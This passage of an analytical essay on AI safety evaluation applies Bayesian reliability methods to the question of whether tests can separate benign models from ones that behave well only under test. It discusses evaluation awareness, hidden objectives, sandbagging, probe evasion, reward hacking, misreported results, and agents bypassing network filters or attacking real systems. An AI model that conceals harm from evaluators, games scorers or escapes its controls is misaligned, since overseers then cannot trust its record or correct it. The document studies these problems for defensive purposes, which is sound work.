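Which of these quantities matters depends on how long the system will run. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a formula for the lowest probability that a system will handle its next m demands without failing. For the example above, the formula gives the following results after 10,000 passes.

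| Further demands | Lowest probability of no failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.996 |
| 10,000 | 0.974 |
| 100,000 | 0.927 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.905 |

The answer reflects the low failure rate over short periods but falls towards 0.9 over long ones, because a system with any flaw will eventually fail. Salako and Muhammad prove that the limit is always the smallest posterior credence that the software is free of faults. A developer who plans to run a model for a billion conversations is therefore relying mainly on this credence, which testing didn't improve.

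Each row of the table also comes from a different worst prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn against reusing the prior that is most pessimistic for one question to answer another, because the result always errs towards optimism. In the example, the prior that maximizes the expected failure rate gives a credence of 0.962 that the system never fails. Reporting that as the cautious answer would substantially overstate the true minimum of 0.9.

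The method avoids belief inertia because every prior gives a fixed credence of 0.9 to the hypothesis that the system is perfect, which predicts every pass. This limits how much an extreme distribution of the other 0.1 can matter. A single failure removes this limit, because it rules out perfection and leaves a set of priors with no restriction at all. The worst-case failure rate then rises to 1, even if the system passed the 10,000 other tests. To learn anything after a failure, the assessor must have assumed something beforehand about how often an imperfect system fails.

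Leaving the shape of the prior open increases the amount of failure-free testing needed to reach a given confidence. Salako and Muhammad consider an assessor who wants to be 99 per cent sure that software will handle its next 46 demands. With a uniform prior over the failure probability, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. They then keep only three facts about that prior: the probabilities it gives to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Under the worst prior that fits these facts, the assessor needs 46,861 demands without a failure.

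The two priors differ only in where they put the probability within each interval. The uniform prior spreads most of it over failure rates so high that a few dozen demands would expose them. The worst prior concentrates it at about one failure in 4,200 demands, a rate that takes far more testing to rule out. An assessor with no reason to prefer the uniform prior therefore needs ten times as much testing as originally calculated.

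### Prior confidence and test miles

A cautious method doesn't always require more testing. The 2020 study by Zhao and colleagues used the American fatality rate for human drivers, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as a benchmark for self-driving cars. An earlier analysis by the RAND Corporation had found that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. The detection formula gives the same figure, since ln(20) divided by the human fatality rate is 275 million miles.

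Zhao and colleagues instead asked how many miles would raise the lowest posterior credence to 95 per cent. The answer depends on the assessor's prior confidence that the cars meet an engineering goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers.

| Method | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| RAND's classical test | 275 million |
| Conservative, 90% prior confidence in the goal | 69 million |
| Conservative, 10% prior confidence in the goal | 476 million |

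The classical figure is the distance that a car no safer than a human driver would have less than a 5 per cent chance of driving without a death. Unlike the conservative figures, it does not depend on the prior confidence that the car is safe. Raising that confidence from 10 to 90 per cent multiplies the prior odds by 81 and reduces the conservative figure by about 400 million miles.

The source of the 90 per cent therefore matters. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple backup system, separate from the car's machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional methods. They also point out that no amount of driving can support a claim stronger than the engineering goal, because the assessor hasn't stated any confidence that the car does better than that. An AI developer could use the same arithmetic, but would need a comparable reason to be strongly confident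 before testing that the model is benign, and the model's clean test record can't provide one.

### When tests aren't independent

All these figures assume that each test is independent of the others. Suppose the evaluator's 300,000 tests consist of 3,000 groups of 100 near-copies, and a model always passes or fails a whole group together. The 300,000 tests then provide only as much evidence as 3,000 independent ones. The likelihood ratio for H against B is 0.97 instead of 0.05, and the credence in H still ranges from about 0.10 to 0.39.

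In their 2020 framework for neural networks, Zhao and colleagues wrote that they believed dependence between tests makes a negligible difference when failures are rare or absent, but that this needed further study. Later work has not supported that belief. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) used a model with two unknowns, the overall probability of failure and the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another. If the second is much higher than the first, both failures and successes come in clusters.

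In the extreme case, every test of a system has the same result as the first. A system with an overall failure probability of one in 10,000 then has a 0.9999 chance of passing every test, whether there are ten or ten million. Such a system might look excellent because the tests are easier than typical cases, or because the answer checker is missing the failures.

Salako and Zhao found that if an assessor gives any credence at all to this kind of clustering, a long clean record can eventually lower the worst-case confidence in the system. Take an assessor who is 75 per cent confident that the failure probability is at most one in 100,000, and who needs to show that it is at most one in 10,000. If she gives clustering a probability of 5 per cent, her worst-case confidence changes like this:

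| Passes | Assuming independence | With 5% credence in clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 35,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 100,000 | more than 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 500,000 | more than 0.99 | 0.09 |

The decline follows from what the hypotheses predict, though it looks paradoxical. In the worst case, a good system fails exactly once in 100,000 tests on average, so it has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing 500,000 tests without a failure. A bad system with perfectly clustered results would almost certainly pass them all, so in this case the failure-free record favours the bad system.

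The decline disappears if the system might be perfect. In Salako and Zhao (2022), *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, an assessor is 70 per cent confident that a reactor's protection software has no faults. Failure-free tests then steadily raise her worst-case confidence toward a limit below 1. With 5 per cent credence in clustering, the limit is 0.70/(0.70 + 0.05), or about 0.93. At that limit, the only possibilities left are a perfect system and one whose faults the tests never reach. Like B and H, these two predict further passes equally well, and Salako and Zhao conclude that the assessor needs other evidence to distinguish them.

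A few failures can help evaluators become confident in a system. An isolated failure followed by a success shows that the system's results are not perfectly clustered, and after that a long run of successes can again raise confidence towards 1. When a model occasionally fails tests in an ordinary way, evaluators have some assurance that the tests can detect failures, but less assurance that they can detect kinds of failure they have never produced.

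### When deployment differs from testing

The calculations so far also assume that the system faces the same conditions in use as under test. The study of self-driving cars relaxes this assumption in an example where a car has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death, enough to establish its safety there, and is about to operate in City B. If the assessor is certain that the car will be at least as safe in City B, it needs no further testing. At 99 per cent confidence, it needs about 19 million more miles in City B, and at 80 per cent it needs about 170 million.

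More failure-free miles in City A lower these figures at first but raise them beyond some point, which Zhao and colleagues call a "too good to be true" case. The worst prior gives a small probability to the car being almost perfect in City A and unsafe in City B. An extremely long clean record in City A favours this possibility over the car being merely very good in both cities, and only driving in City B can provide evidence against it. H is the same kind of possibility, with the tests as City A and deployment as City B.

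Srivastava proves a limit on how much an evaluator can learn about deployment without such evidence. He considers models that behave differently on some set of inputs, which he calls triggers. The cause need not be sinister. A car might have trouble with snow, which was rare in its test data but is common where its owner lives. He uses four quantities, written here as follows:

- e is the highest probability that a test input is a trigger.
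- d is the lowest probability that a deployment input is a trigger.
- L is the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- m is the number of tests.

The evaluator draws test inputs at random, sees only the model's outputs, and estimates the average harm the model will do in deployment. The model is either safe or unsafe. The two versions respond identically to ordinary inputs and completely differently to triggers. Srivastava shows that, for at least one of the two, any method of estimation has an average error of at least

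(dL/4)(1 − e)ᵐ

With e = 0.00001, m = 10,000, d = 0.5 and L = 1, this is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. The two possible levels of harm are only 0.5 apart, so an error of 0.11 is large.

The proof uses the 90 per cent chance that no test input is a trigger, in which case the safe and unsafe versions produce identical records. The evaluator must then give the same estimate for both, though the harm differs by at least dL. The formula understates the evaluator's error. If the true harm is either 0 or 0.5, the best estimate after a clean record is about 0.24, and its average error is also about 0.24 whichever version is real.

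The factor (1 − e)ᵐ again distinguishes a small difference in predictions from no difference. After 300,000 failure-free tests the bound falls to about 0.006, because the evaluator would probably have met a trigger by then. If e is exactly zero, the bound stays at 0.125 however many tests are run.

Evaluators can also test adaptively, using each answer to choose the next question. Srivastava's separate bound for this kind of testing, (eL/4)(1 − me), is only about 0.000002 with the same numbers. It is so small because it covers a family of cases in which triggers are, on average, no more common in deployment than in the tests, which leaves very little harm to misjudge. It therefore doesn't show that adaptive testing is 50,000 times as accurate. Adaptive testing gains nothing in these cases, since every question has the same small chance of reaching a trigger. Srivastava has to add an unproven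 cryptographic assumption to get a large gap between testing and deployment against an adaptive evaluator.

Both results describe the worst case. Srivastava states that they don't show that ordinary training produces models like this. Real triggers may also have a pattern that a good evaluator could find. The passive bound is most useful for checking claims. A developer who reports 10,000 clean tests as proof that a model is safe in deployment must also be assuming that dangerous inputs are either reasonably common in the tests or rare in use.

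### Harm that starts late

Evidence from deployment avoids the difference between testing and use, but a harmful model might also behave well for a while in deployment. Salako and Zhao note that their model cannot represent failures that depend on time. But if a benign model never does harm and a harmful one starts after an unknown delay, the likelihood ratio for H against B after t harmless uses is the probability, given H, that the harm would not have started yet. The strength of the evidence against H therefore depends on how that probability falls as t grows.

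If a model of type H does harm in one use out of a thousand, the likelihood ratio falls exponentially with the number of harmless uses, t. The earlier figure of about 4,200 harmless uses for the most suspicious committee member to reach odds of 1:99 was based on that rate. Suppose instead that this member is unsure of the rate and gives it an exponential distribution with a mean of one in a thousand, which makes low rates more probable than high ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1/(1 + t/1,000), and the member needs 65,000 harmless uses to reach 1:99.

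The member might know even less, and not know whether the delay is closer to ten uses or ten million. One way to represent this is to treat each tenfold range of delays, from one use to a billion, as equally probable. The likelihood ratio is then 1 − log₁₀(t)/9, so each tenfold increase in harmless uses subtracts only 1/9 from it. Reaching odds of 1:99 takes about 730 million uses. The table gives this member's credence in H under each assumption.

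| Harmless uses | Rate known to be 1 in 1,000 | Rate uncertain, with mean 1 in 1,000 | Delay of unknown scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | less than 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| 100,000 | less than 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | less than 0.001 | less than 0.001 | 0.18 |

The last column resembles the system that passed 10,000 tests. Between a thousand and a million harmless uses, the member's credence in H falls by less than half, but the probability that the next use will start the harm falls almost a thousandfold, from about 2 in 100,000 to about 3 in 100 million. A record of harmless uses is therefore good evidence that the model is safe for the next few uses, but much less reassuring over a longer period. After a thousand harmless uses, the probability of harm starting within the next thousand is about 1.5 per cent. After a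 million, the probability of it starting within the next million is about 1.8 per cent.

An evaluator who assumes nothing about the delay does even worse. Their credal set includes some distributions on which the harm would almost certainly have started by now and others on which it would almost certainly start later. As harmless use continues, their lowest credence in H falls towards zero while their highest stays at 0.4, so the range widens. To lower the top of the range, the evaluator has to assume some limit on how long a harmful model would plausibly run before the harm starts.

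The unit used to measure the delay also matters. A popular model can reach a million uses in an afternoon, but if the harm depends on the date, those uses count as one afternoon's evidence. If every copy of the model responds to the same outside event, running more copies is like repeating perfectly correlated tests and adds no evidence. Until the event happens, quiet operation is equally probable under H and B, so the odds don't change. An evaluator who could stage the event convincingly would learn more from one trial than from all the quiet uses before it.

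## Whether AI evaluations can separate benign from harmful models

An evaluator can learn from a staged event only if the model takes it for a real one. How closely H and B match in actual tests therefore depends on how reliably models recognize those tests. Evidence of an internal difference between H and B could also change their relative odds, even if the two behave identically when tested.

### The non-identifiability theorem

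Santos-Grueiro proves that test behaviour cannot single out one hypothesis about a model's dispositions when three conditions hold:

- Evaluators observe the model in only a finite set of interactions.
- The model's behaviour can depend on cues that correlate with testing, such as the format of a prompt.
- Two different hypotheses predict identical behaviour throughout the tests and different behaviour elsewhere.

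The probability of a test record depends on what the evaluators do and how the model responds, averaged over the cues that the model might receive during testing. The evaluators follow the same protocol under both hypotheses, and by the third condition the model's responses have the same probabilities under both. Every possible record is therefore equally probable under either hypothesis, so no rule for judging records can tell the hypotheses apart better than chance.

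The theorem depends mostly on its third condition, which assumes that an indistinguishable pair exists. Whether the theorem applies to a particular model and set of tests is an empirical question. Santos-Grueiro therefore calls the result conditional, and offers two demonstrations that the conditions can be met.

In the first, a simulated agent crosses a grid that contains lava. The test layouts always have guardrails, but only half of the deployment layouts do. One agent avoids the lava everywhere, while another takes a dangerous shortcut when it detects few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the other 0.008 per cent. In deployment, the careful agent failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the other 48.4 per cent. The 100,000 tests with guardrails could not expose the second agent, but a single test without them would have had about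 a 97 per cent chance of doing so.

The other demonstration used a version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, that gave one of two harmless labels depending on whether its instructions described a test or a deployment. With the standard wording, it gave the right label every time on prompts that were not in its training data. Santos-Grueiro then reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

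| Reworded instructions | Test label | Deployment label | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a test (1,440 trials) | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Describing deployment (1,440 trials) | 501 | 1 | 938 |

The model was right in only 15.9 per cent of these trials. The rewording disrupted the switch between labels, but it revealed the deployment label only once in 2,880 trials. An evaluator would at least have noticed that the answers depended heavily on wording.

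Santos-Grueiro argues that the experiment is also a reply to people who expect training to favour simpler models without such a switch. The experiment does show that developers can deliberately produce a switch with ordinary training methods. But the odds of H against B depend on how often those methods produce one by accident, which is a separate matter.

### Evidence without identification

The theorem shows only that tests cannot single out one hypothesis, so tests may still provide some evidence about H. H covers many possible models, and some may be worse than others at passing tests.

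Suppose that testing has ruled out O, so the committee's credences in H run from 0.10 to 0.40, and that each member splits that credence equally between versions of H that never fail a test and careless versions that fail one test in a hundred. After 500 more independent passes, the careless versions have almost no credence left, and the credences in H run from about 0.05 to 0.25. Further passes won't help distinguish the remaining versions from a benign model. But the drop in the highest credence could change a decision about release.

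How far tests can go therefore depends on how often a model of type H mistakes them for deployment. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, derives a limit on how differently a model can behave in the two settings. If M is the greatest harm an action can do, and I is the information (in natural units) that the available cues carry about the setting, then

difference in expected harm ≤ M × √(2I)

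Suppose M is 1 and tests and deployment are equally common. The limit is 0.10 if the cues let a model guess its setting correctly 55 per cent of the time, but if they let it guess correctly 80 per cent of the time, the limit rises to 0.62, which offers little reassurance. The limit also assumes that an action does equal harm in both settings. Deleting a file in a sandbox may hurt nobody, so a model could behave identically in both settings and still do far more damage in deployment.

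Evaluators can catch a harmful model when it mistakes a test for deployment. A model of type H that guesses correctly 80 per cent of the time, and acts on every guess, will misbehave in one test in five. Nineteen independent passes would then lower even the highest credence in H from 0.40 to below 0.01. A more cautious model, which misbehaved only when it was almost certain that nobody was testing it, would pass far more tests but do less harm in deployment.

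### How well models recognize tests

The best measurements of how well models can tell tests from real use come from asking them directly. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked twelve models which were which. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

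These figures depend on the method. Which model wrote the deployment transcripts accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like they seemed. Questions chosen to suit one model could understate another's score by up to 0.08. The transcripts came from public sources and may not resemble any company's real traffic. Li and colleagues regard direct questioning as giving an upper limit on the ability to recognize tests, because a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. But they acknowledge that this assumes honest answers, which a model of type H would have a reason not to give.

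A model with a score of 0.89 can still make many mistakes, but it may also be able to hide a lot of harm. Suppose a model's impressions of how test-like its situation is follow two bell curves of equal width, one for tests and one for deployment. At a score of 0.89, a model that acted only on the strongest signs of deployment could misbehave in about 9 per cent of real conversations and in only one test in 1,000. At 0.76, it could misbehave in about 2 per cent of real conversations with the same rate of misbehaviour in tests. Evaluators would need about 3,000 independent tests for a 95 per cent chance of catching either model. On these assumptions, H and B predict different test results, but the difference can be small enough for an ordinary test suite to miss.

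Newer models probably recognize tests more often than older ones. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, released about two months earlier.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A benign model may be just as good at recognizing tests as a harmful one, so this ability alone does little to distinguish H from B. The two hypotheses differ in how the model uses it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognizing a test from saying so and from acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

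Models may recognize a test without mentioning it, so their answers are a poor guide to what they recognize. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could distinguish tests from ordinary conversations in all six open models studied. Yet when the models answered questions from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign that it was aware of being tested. The strength of the internal signal for a question also barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

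In several experiments, recognizing a test made models behave better. In 2025 Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models often reasoned about being evaluated, and the researchers found that this reasoning reduced covert actions and that removing it increased them. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from recognizing the tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar result from Anthropic, in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's expressed awareness of being tested made misaligned actions more likely in some cases.

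*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on how much models cheat when told they are in a test. The task tempted models to cheat, and in one of two conditions the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. That line reduced cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent, but cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and few real tests are labelled so plainly. If the result holds, labelled tests would understate Fable 5.2's rate of cheating nearly fivefold. Repeated testing would still be likely to detect it, since at a rate of 7 per cent, a hundred independent runs would have more than a 99.9 per cent chance of catching at least one case.

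Other evidence suggests that recognizing a test does not always make a model behave better. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on what they do. It also cites evidence that recognizing a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian report on an OpenAI article of December 2026, says that models that reasoned more about how they were being scored heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. Tests would then make those models look worse than they are. One possible reason is that a model sees no harm in ignoring a warning when it thinks the scenario is simulated.

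A model's recognition that it is being tested can make the results too optimistic or too pessimistic, and a developer needs to know which. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2. In its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs of test awareness that shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

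Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model had so often mentioned being tested. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, and thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the same rating for Mythos 5.2. The evaluator's refusal is compatible with these ratings if the ratings rest on more than test behaviour.

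### Misconduct that came to light

Evaluation awareness has not stopped tests from finding serious problems. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A benign model, as the evaluator example defines it, would have passed these tests, so the failure rules out the hypothesis that the model is benign, as a single failure does for the evaluator's committee.

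Tests also separate models from one another. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI, measured how often models exploit flaws in a scoring system to get a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The high rate is easy to interpret, but the low one could mean either that the model rarely cheats or that it recognizes this kind of test. OpenAI's report of increased awareness makes the second explanation harder to dismiss.

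Even a failure can be hard to detect. When peralice ran Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat, the model seemed to cheat on almost none of them, and the few cases that the automatic grader flagged looked like grader errors. Closer inspection showed that in those cases the model had misreported the numbers in its own solutions. If the evaluators had recorded only the model's account of its work, those runs would have counted as passes.

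Some misconduct has come to light outside formal tests. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Knowing that they were being evaluated seems to have led these agents to cause harm, whereas a model of type H would have behaved well.

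These incidents are strong evidence that the models involved weren't benign, but they don't show that the models were of type H. Showing that would require the models to have passed comparable tests first. The models look more like O, because they misbehaved where developers could catch them. A list of detected incidents leaves out any model that has so far concealed its harmful behaviour, so it can't show how common such models are or whether harmful models usually reveal themselves.

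### Looking inside the model

H and B may predict different internal activity even if they predict the same outputs. A model that checks for signs of testing before deciding whether to behave well does something that a benign model need not do. Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes adding internal states to the record. The theorem's proof then fails if those states have different probabilities under H and B, even when every output is the same. He doesn't claim that current tools can reliably find such differences.

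Researchers can also intervene on a model's internal activity, for example by suppressing its internal signal that it is under test. B predicts that the model will then go on behaving well, while H predicts that it may start to misbehave. Similarly, the two causal models of X and Y fit the same data but make different predictions about what happens when someone changes X. In the experiments by Heidari and colleagues, however, strong interventions degraded the models' performance, and one model returned empty answers. A change in behaviour after a strong intervention might reflect damage to the model, so researchers need to compare it with the effect of an equally strong intervention in a random direction.

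Audits of models with planted goals provide the most direct evidence that examining a model's internals can help. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the systems that score its answers, and to conceal this goal. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The comparison favours fuller access, but it doesn't show how much the internals contributed, because the training data also held clues.

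The UK AI Security Institute had less success in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell these from the benign ones. Methods that used only behaviour failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one, while methods that used the models' internals looked more promising. The result is worrying because the first team was trying to make detection difficult, as a model hiding its aims might.

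### Whether internal evidence has the same problem

Internal evidence may also face a version of the identification problem. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and used standard statistical methods to find apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks can go wrong in a similar way. Most of the popular methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In a simple demonstration, a probe used the internal activity of an untrained language model to sort film reviews into positive and negative with better than trivial accuracy.

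Researchers can easily correct some of these errors by running the same analysis on a randomized network and discounting whatever it finds there. A harder problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. Networks often contain more than one pathway that could produce the same behaviour. If researchers disable one and nothing changes, they may conclude that it had no role, when another pathway has taken over. An auditor who disabled one trigger for harmful behaviour could make the same mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions in such cases, and explicit tests of each explanation against its rivals.

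I don't think this objection rules out detecting H. A detector can be useful without explaining a model correctly, just as a blood test can identify a disease before anyone understands why the test works. The detector needs a different probability of raising a flag under H than under B. But without an explanation, it is much harder to know whether the detector will work on models unlike those used to validate it.

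### A detector with known error rates

Suppose a detector flags 80 per cent of models of type H and 5 per cent of benign models (type B), and everyone on the committee accepts these rates. Before they use the detector, their credences in H range from 0.10 to 0.40. If it flags a model, the likelihood ratio for H against B is 0.80/0.05, or 16, and the range becomes about 0.64 to 0.91. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, and the range becomes about 0.02 to 0.12.

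Either detector result brings the committee to agreement, which no number of passes could do. With a release limit of 0.25, the committee is split before using the detector. Afterwards, every member supports release if there is no flag and opposes it if there is one.

### A detector with an unknown hit rate

Now suppose the 80 per cent hit rate comes from tests on models with planted goals, and nobody knows how well the detector works on harmful models that arise by accident. Its hit rate on those could be anything from 5 to 80 per cent. The false-alarm rate is still 5 per cent.

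*Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods* (Halpern and Pucella, 2014) proposes calculating the result separately for each possibility and reporting the whole range. In its example, someone tosses either Bob's coin, which is fair, or Alice's, which either has two heads or lands heads three times in four. If the tossed coin is equally likely to be Bob's or Alice's, one toss of heads raises the credence that it is Alice's to 0.67 if her coin has two heads, or to 0.60 if it is the other kind.

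If the detector's hit rate is 80 per cent, the results are the same as before. If the hit rate is 5 per cent, it equals the false-alarm rate, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result does not change the credences. Across these two hit rates, the credences in H run from about 0.02 to 0.40 after no flag, and from 0.10 to about 0.91 after a flag. Both ranges are wider than the original range of 0.10 to 0.40, so this is a case of dilation.

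More tosses would settle whose coin it is, because both of Alice's possible coins land heads more often than Bob's. After a hundred heads in a row, the credence that the coin is hers is close to 1 in either case. More detector readings don't have this effect. Halpern and Pucella point out that someone who takes many readings with one sensor has to assume that they all have the same unknown reliability. If the detector's hit rate is 5 per cent, a hundred readings without a flag are as uninformative as one, and the top of the range stays at 0.40.

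A precise Bayesian could avoid the widening by averaging over the hit rates. If every rate from 5 to 80 per cent is equally likely, the average is 42.5 per cent, and the committee's range after no flag is 0.06 to 0.29. This may be a sensible working estimate, but the narrowing comes from assuming that the rates are equally likely, which no experiment on planted goals has tested.

### What validation would need to show

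The detector becomes useful once evaluators can rule out the lowest hit rates. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 5 per cent, the table shows the less favourable end of the committee's range after each result.

| Lowest hit rate not ruled out | Highest credence in H after no flag | Lowest credence in H after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.12 | 0.64 |

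Validation would have to establish a hit rate above 52.5 per cent for the absence of a flag to bring every member below the release limit of 0.25. This would not need a large sample if representative harmful models were available. If the detector flagged 16 out of 20 such models, the usual 95 per cent interval for its hit rate would run from about 56 to 94 per cent. At 56 per cent, the highest credence after no flag is about 0.23.

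Representative test cases are hard to find. Testing the detector on 1,000 models with planted goals would measure its hit rate on such models very precisely, but its hit rate on models that acquired their goals accidentally could still be anywhere between 5 and 80 per cent. Pollsters have the same problem with people who refuse to answer. Evaluators could reduce this uncertainty by planting goals in many different ways, including ways the detector's designers don't know about, and checking whether the hit rate holds up. If it stayed near 80 per cent across very different methods, they would have a reason to expect a similar rate on accidental cases, whereas a sharp drop with each new method would be a reason to doubt it.

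Models that went wrong unintentionally would be even better test cases. If the difference that peralice found in Fable 5.2 is real, developers could check whether a detector that hasn't seen the model's behaviour flags it. Such cases are also a biased sample, because developers know about them only through some other method. The detector may also miss the models that every other method misses.

Evaluators also need to check the false-alarm rate, which requires models they know to be benign. A clean test record doesn't show that a model is benign, since H predicts one too. The benign models should also be as good at recognizing tests as the harmful ones. Otherwise the detector might learn to flag test recognition and raise false alarms on benign models that can recognize tests.

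Finally, evaluators would have to repeat the validation if developers used the detector in training. Santos-Grueiro trained models to hide from a probe which of two settings they were in, hoping this would stop them behaving badly in one of the settings. He tried this with three kinds of bad behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false beliefs, in one Qwen model and one Llama model. In Llama, all three disappeared at some training strengths and came back at higher ones. In Qwen, one disappeared along with the signal the probe detected, and another was unaffected. The third, agreement with false beliefs, is the most worrying case for a detector. The probe's accuracy fell to about chance at roughly half the maximum training strength, but the behaviour continued until the strength was close to its maximum. Between those strengths, a detector based on that probe would have missed the misbehaviour.
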